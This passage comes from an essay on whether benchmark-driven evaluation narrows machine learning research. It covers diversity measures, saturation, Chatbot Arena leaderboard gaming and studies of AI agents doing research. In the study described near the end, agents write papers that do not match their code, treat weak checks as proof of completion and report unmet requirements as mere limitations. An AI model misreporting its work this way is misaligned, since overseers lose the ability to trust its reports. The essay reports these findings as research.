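Here $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is larger when they rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart. If each has half the papers, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one has 90 per cent of the papers, diversity falls to 0.072.

On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Some further checks showed a decline. Research involving companies was less diverse than other research, though several leading universities, including Stanford and MIT, were among the institutions with the least diverse research.

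Benchmarks alone don't explain the timing. Diversity grew fastest just after deep learning's success on ImageNet, when benchmarks already had great prestige. Klinger and colleagues did not measure the use of benchmarks, and they discuss other causes, such as the cost of hardware and the commercial interests of large companies. Preprints also include work that reviewers rejected, so any narrowing among them must come from what researchers choose to write, perhaps because they anticipate what reviewers will say.

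Concentration has since become much more obvious. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 5 papers on large language models at ACL, the main conference on language processing, in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which divides AI research into 150 topics, suggests that the growing dominance of deep learning may have overshadowed other topics. These findings fit Stanley's worry about convergence, but researchers may have moved to language models because the models worked so well. Also, 447 papers on one topic can contain many different ideas.

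Lotfi and colleagues also cite an analysis of 41 million research papers by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026). They report that it found AI tools increase individual scientists' output but narrow the range of themes scientists pursue collectively. The analysis concerns the use of AI as a tool across science, so it is not evidence about how machine learning researchers judge each other's methods.

### Saturated and unfair benchmarks

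Two other studies concern the benchmarks themselves. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and asked how many were saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together, near the highest score so far, for anyone to rank them reliably. Their index runs from 0 to 1:

$$S=\exp(-R^2),\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

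Here $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ is the fifth best, and SE is the estimated error in the difference between them. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as nearly half, while Lotfi and colleagues, citing them, call saturation "the norm".

The count also depends on how one estimates the error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large tests from dominating. On a hypothetical test of 400 questions, where the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth best 88, the square root is 20, which gives an error of about 10 points and an index of 0.96. Using all 400 questions would give an error of 2.2 points and an index of 0.44, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions on their own data, the order of the benchmarks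 changed little, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

Saturation can be good news, as Akhtar and colleagues stress, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. It is not direct evidence about the ideas a field has dropped. But it matters when a reviewer insists on a gain of a tenth of a percent, because on a saturated benchmark a gain that small may be due to chance.

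The other study describes cheating, or something close to it, on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. Because votes are noisy, the best of 27 scores will tend to overstate the model's quality. Singh and colleagues, some of whom disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models, recommend publishing every score and limiting private tests. These are sensible remedies for an unfair ranking, but Stanley's objection applies to fair rankings too.

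### Losses nobody can observe

None of these studies can identify an idea that would have succeeded if researchers had pursued it. Lotfi and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Every neglected idea they name eventually did well, and if the real losses are invisible, no evidence could refute the claim that they exist.

They concede that nobody can know what a particular lost idea would have led to, and compare the situation to conservation. Biologists can't say which vanished species would have proved essential, yet most people accept that it is worth protecting many species. They argue that the narrowing of research is visible even if the resulting harm is not, and that less variety means a loss on average when nobody knows which directions will matter. They do not blame benchmarks alone, but think it plausible that benchmarks make the narrowing worse by rewarding groups with large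 computing budgets.

The comparison with species is a good argument for keeping neglected lines of research alive in case they prove useful, but it cannot show that benchmarks have harmed the field. It also doesn't establish how much effort this would require. Keeping one line alive takes years of people's careers, and there are far more possible ideas than species. Lotfi and colleagues think the risk is worth taking because, if they are wrong, the field loses only some efficiency.

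The claim is also more testable than the objection implies. Nobody can rerun the history of neural networks, but a conference could accept some borderline papers at random and compare their later influence with that of similar papers it rejected. One of the reforms Lotfi and colleagues propose would make this comparison possible.

### Making room for low scores

They want to keep benchmarks and add other routes to publication. The first is to score papers under several rules and accept the best under each. Suppose a conference has two places and rates papers out of ten. Paper A gets 9 for performance and 2 for novelty, paper B gets 2 and 9, and paper C gets 6 for both. If the conference averages the ratings, C comes first and A and B tie for the other place. If it takes the best paper under each rule, A and B get in and C does not. The NeurIPS category for concept papers is a partial step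 towards this, although the organisers don't promise it a share of the places.

The second proposal is a partial lottery. Reviewers would first remove papers that fail a basic standard, and chance would help decide among those of nearly equal merit. Lotfi and colleagues argue that busy reviewers rely on signals they can check quickly, such as a score. Reviewers who all take the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so adding more reviewers doesn't help. A lottery would break this pattern, but only for papers that meet the basic standard. If that standard includes competitive results, method B would be removed before the draw.

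They would also treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign that a paper may be challenging accepted ideas. The GAN reviews fit this view, as does Stanley's suggestion that one enthusiastic judge might be enough to fund a project. Yet Lotfi and colleagues also describe peer review as noisy, with large differences between reviewers, so some disagreement must come from haste or misunderstanding. An editor would need to read the reviews closely to tell why the reviewers disagreed.

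Finally, they call for protected venues and funding for communities with their own standards, similar to Stanley's imaginary *Journal of AI Discovery*. They cite a 2007 model by Kevin Zollman in which loosely connected groups of scientists agree more slowly but are more likely to reach the right answer. Some of this separation already exists. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, journals give more attention to older approaches such as expert systems, while conferences favour robotics and deep learning. Journal coverage has not returned expert systems to the centre of the field, but it keeps the work available to anyone who finds a use for it.

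Such places could shelter poor work from criticism. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot tell a neglected masterpiece from a paper that deserves its neglect. They reply that protected work would still have to excel at something, such as rigour, clarity or novelty, and that protection would be temporary, followed by a check on what the work had led to. These safeguards are reasonable, but the time limit fits poorly with their own examples. The LSTM took about a decade to attract much notice, and neural networks as a whole took longer. A limit short enough to prevent much waste might well have ended protection for both too early.

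## Whether rapid progress on benchmarks answers the critique

Machine learning has made obvious gains, while nobody can identify the ideas it has lost. A field stuck at a local optimum ought to stop improving, but AI has improved very quickly.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It also scored 95.8 per cent on the previous test in the series, on which OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 per cent eighteen months earlier (Chollet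 et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

These scores show no sign of a plateau, which fits badly with Stanley's worry in spring 2025 that the leading laboratories were converging on a local optimum. He may yet prove right, and he would expect a field that selects for scores to get higher scores. He doubts that higher scores lead to the discoveries people ultimately want, so success outside the benchmarks is a better test.

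### A conjecture proved in three days

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was a long-open mathematical problem about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

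Here somebody chose an ambitious goal, pursued it directly and reached it. Stanley could answer that the goal was only a step or so away by then, because mathematicians had developed the techniques and AI companies had built the models. That may be true, but if every ambitious goal is judged to have been modest once someone reaches it, no success can count as evidence against his argument.

Stanley's better answer is that a conjecture guides a search differently from a benchmark. A half-finished proof has no reliable score, so a mathematician has to judge which partial results look promising. The proof is therefore strong evidence against a general rule that people should not aim at distant goals, but weaker evidence that they should judge each step by a score.

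Some benchmarks now consist of open problems. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved questions from mathematical research. A model that solves one both raises its score and makes a discovery. However, Stanley cares most about questions that nobody has thought to ask, which the collection cannot include.

### Methods that benchmarks rescued

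Stanley describes benchmarks as a threat to unfashionable ideas, but they have also rescued some. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and archives to trace how AI research came to depend on benchmarks. Until the late 1980s, the field was in some ways what Stanley would like it to be. Funders gave generous grants with little oversight, and researchers pursued many theories of intelligence without a common measure. But the rival camps had no way to settle their disagreements. Programs that reasoned from hand-written rules fell short of what researchers had promised, and funders withdrew their support.

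In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed a contest in speech recognition. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from unseen recordings would win a grant, and all contestants would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model, which uses statistics to find the most likely words. The statistical system won narrowly, and the next year it won decisively. Researchers had known about such models since the 1960s, but linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

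In this case, expert taste kept a good idea out of the field until its benchmark scores got it accepted. Stanley's imaginary journal, whose reviewers are not allowed to discuss results, could well have rejected hidden Markov models as uninteresting. It might also have rejected AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design was nearly identical to a 1989 network's, and the main innovation was to train a much larger version on graphics cards. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says there was a stigma around deep learning, and that without benchmarks like ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to embrace it.

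Koch and Peterson also support Stanley in part. They say that state-of-the-art results replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for publication at the main conferences. Under that rule, the safest career choice is to make small changes to the leading method. Publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on other methods stagnated.

Yet for about 25 years before that, researchers used benchmarks and still worked on a variety of methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. Data and computing power were scarce, so the methods were about equally accurate, and reviewers also valued theory and efficiency. The field narrowed when one method could reliably turn more data and computing power into better scores, which suggests that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. *The Social Structure of Scientific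 Evaluation* adds that because deep learning is so opaque, it became harder to judge research by anything other than benchmarks. That is a problem for Stanley's proposal too, since an expert who can't tell why a network works has less to base a judgement on.

Koch and Peterson conclude that AI challenges the belief that science needs free exploration to progress. They think it is impossible to say whether the resulting monoculture is better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge.

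### Why the rankings held up

David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), attributes much of the field's speed to what he calls frictionless reproducibility. Lotfi and colleagues summarise this as the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. It lets researchers compare methods directly and build on each other's work with little coordination. Lotfi and colleagues also cite Benjamin Recht's commentary *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024), which likens machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. This is close to Stanley's own analogy, but Recht uses it to describe how the field came to move so fast.

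Easy comparisons are useful only if they are accurate, and statisticians had reason to expect that benchmark comparisons would not be. Textbooks advise keeping test data locked away, because people who test against it repeatedly will start fitting their methods to it, but machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet. For this reason, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) repeats the phrase in its introduction to an interview with him.

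Hardt has written a book on the subject, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains that benchmarks worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though the scores do not. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, largely matches their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

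This is good evidence that benchmarks identified the better of the existing methods. Stanley, however, is concerned with what a method could become. A ranking that holds on every dataset can still reverse within a decade, as the ranking of neural networks and support vector machines did between 2002 and 2012. According to an essay from the Stanford AIMS Lab, defenders of benchmarks treat them as a guide to direction, while critics attack them as guarantees of a level of ability. Stanley is an exception among the critics because he objects to using benchmarks to choose a direction.

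Hardt thinks the rankings themselves are now less secure. Models train on huge collections of text from the internet, so nobody knows how much each model's training has prepared it for a test. Training every model on the same preparatory material before testing can correct for this. Current benchmarks also often combine many tasks, and adding weak models to the comparison can then change the order of the strong ones.

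Adding weak models to a benchmark can reverse the order of two stronger models that have not changed. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

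As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers are turning to other models as judges, which tend to score their own answers too highly. Statistical methods can correct this bias using some human judgements, but when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Recent scores are therefore weaker evidence of progress than ImageNet scores were, although this does not apply to proofs checked by computer.

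### Harvesting and planting

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been extraordinarily effective at making AI more capable, but reply that benchmark-driven selection "has harvested more than it has planted". On this view, the breakthrough of 2012 depended on the few researchers who had stuck with neural networks. Stanley's argument about vacuum tubes, which were not invented with computers in mind, leads to the same reply, because graphics chips were not originally developed for AI.

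The history is right, but it doesn't show that benchmarks do harm. The games industry would have made the graphics chips regardless of what machine learning reviewers rewarded. A field can make progress using stepping stones that other people produce, as long as they keep producing them.

Benchmarks have also helped produce ideas that later work built on. Lotfi and colleagues trace attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, to machine translation researchers, whom they describe as a community with its own standards. But Koch and Peterson name language processing, which includes machine translation, as one of the first areas to adopt benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues also mention the U-Net, a network for analysing medical images that other researchers later used to generate pictures. Its inventors had already won a cell-tracking contest with it. Both ideas did well on benchmarks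 in their original field before proving useful elsewhere.

It is hard to think of a success that would count against the harvesting reply, because every achievement builds on earlier work, and some of that work will always have served another purpose. Progress so far does count against the claim that a field run on benchmarks gets trapped. The evidence would be stronger if AI systems that companies had selected by their benchmark scores turned out to be good at open-ended discovery.

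### AI agents with a score to climb

Several studies from 2026 tested AI agents as researchers. Some gave the agents a score to follow and others did not, though none was designed to test Stanley's thesis.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave their agents several. Alignment means making an AI system behave as people intend, and the study covered ten ways of failing at it, including deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small language model. They tested each method on three to five benchmarks and could see how the others' methods had scored. On each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

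$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

A method that lifts a model from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

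Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six people's proposals closed 20 per cent on average. The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison.

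The agents reached their results by hill-climbing, and the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly as their scores rose. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same published technique. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged sufficiently novel, the results were sometimes better, so Stanley's view may still be partly right. Otherwise the study fits his concession that objectives work for modest goals.

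A high score in a study may also not carry over to other settings. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The Decoder reported that nine agents beat the human team on the chosen measure, but that the gains disappeared in production.

### AI agents without a running score

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more open task. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. About half were exploratory, such as finding where a theory of plasma stops predicting what happens. Nine agents each attempted all 15. They could read the conditions from the start, but nobody scored their work while they worked on it.

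None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy, most often because the paper did not match its own code. One missing record was enough to fail a paper, and 128 lacked adequate files or records. But even without the record-keeping requirements, no paper met all the conditions for scientific success. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met at least 90 per cent of those conditions in 4 of its 15 papers and passed the honesty check in 11. It was also the judge, which is a reason for caution about its lead. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, so the result may soon be out of date.

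Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs for the causes. In 58 of them, an agent had accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. In 34, an agent noticed it had not met a requirement but reported this as a limitation or settled for a poorer solution when it should have tried something else.

The contrast with Chen's study suggests that agents do much better when they can use a score to correct course after each attempt, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to establish this. The contrast also doesn't show that agents struggle specifically with exploration, since they also failed on the tasks with a clear number to improve. And the scientists had already decided what would be interesting to pursue, which is the part that matters most to Stanley.

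In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose the research question. All five runs produced a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near the standard of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. These reviewers read only the papers, and Lee's results show how much reviewers can miss that way. A person had also chosen the broad area, and during development, changes to the one or two sentences describing it coincided with large shifts in the agent's questions. So far, agents have shown that they can improve a known score, but there is little evidence that they can choose a good research direction.

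### Situations nobody foresaw

Even a system that does well on every benchmark may fail in a situation that no benchmark covers. Stanley and four co-authors make this argument in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025). The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Before the wheel existed, for instance, nobody could have estimated the probability that someone would invent it. Stanley and his co-authors want AI systems to succeed, or at least fail gracefully, under this kind of uncertainty.

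Lehman and colleagues say that machine learning mostly works by anticipating and training. Researchers collect problems, add variations they can think of, train one system on all of them and hope that it copes with the rest. Evolution instead diversifies and filters. It continually produces different ways of living, and later events remove those that fail. Heavy training on anticipated problems may even make a system more fragile, because it learns to rely on whatever its designers took for granted. Lehman and colleagues compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders relied on models that wrongly ruled out large numbers of defaults at once.

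Stanley and his co-authors use drivers and mussels as their main examples. People who learned to drive in the United States can manage in Britain, but in January 2025 it seemed very ambitious to expect the same of a self-driving car trained only on American roads. Zebra mussels from Europe thrived in the North American Great Lakes, which their ancestors had never encountered. But the mussels are survivors, and species that died on arrival went unnoticed. Evolution has made life as a whole robust while countless lineages went extinct, whereas a passenger needs one particular car to cope. The claim about self-driving cars was also a judgement, not an experimental result. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a benchmark can reward a model for handling unfamiliar rules, although its designers had to think of every game.

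### Safety without an agreed target

Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks are least likely to work for safety. People disagree about what it means for an AI system to be safe, aligned or fair, and some reasonable definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. There is much less room for disagreement about whether a photograph contains a bird or what the rules of Go are. Decades of experience also made researchers confident that higher scores meant more capable systems, but they have no such record for safety. If they settle early on one measure of safety, they may therefore improve scores without making systems safer.

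The missing idea could also come from somewhere unexpected. Lotfi and colleagues cite backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a neural network. Its mathematical core first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. AI researchers could not have set a benchmark for it because they did not know the field needed it.

One reply is that problems this important need more measurement. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers succeeded because researchers could evaluate the results. Lotfi and colleagues agree that safety needs metrics, and object only to using them to decide which research survives before anyone has checked that they track the goal. They probably distinguish too sharply between capability and safety. People also disagree about what makes a good translation, yet translation benchmarks helped to produce much better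 systems. Chen's results suggest that some safety measures can help in a similar way, since methods that scored well on them also reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations that the agents had not trained for.

That check covers only failures that somebody has already recognised. Anthropic says some failures may be so rare or so recent that no benchmark exists for them, and a researcher who finds the first sign of such a failure will have no score to report.
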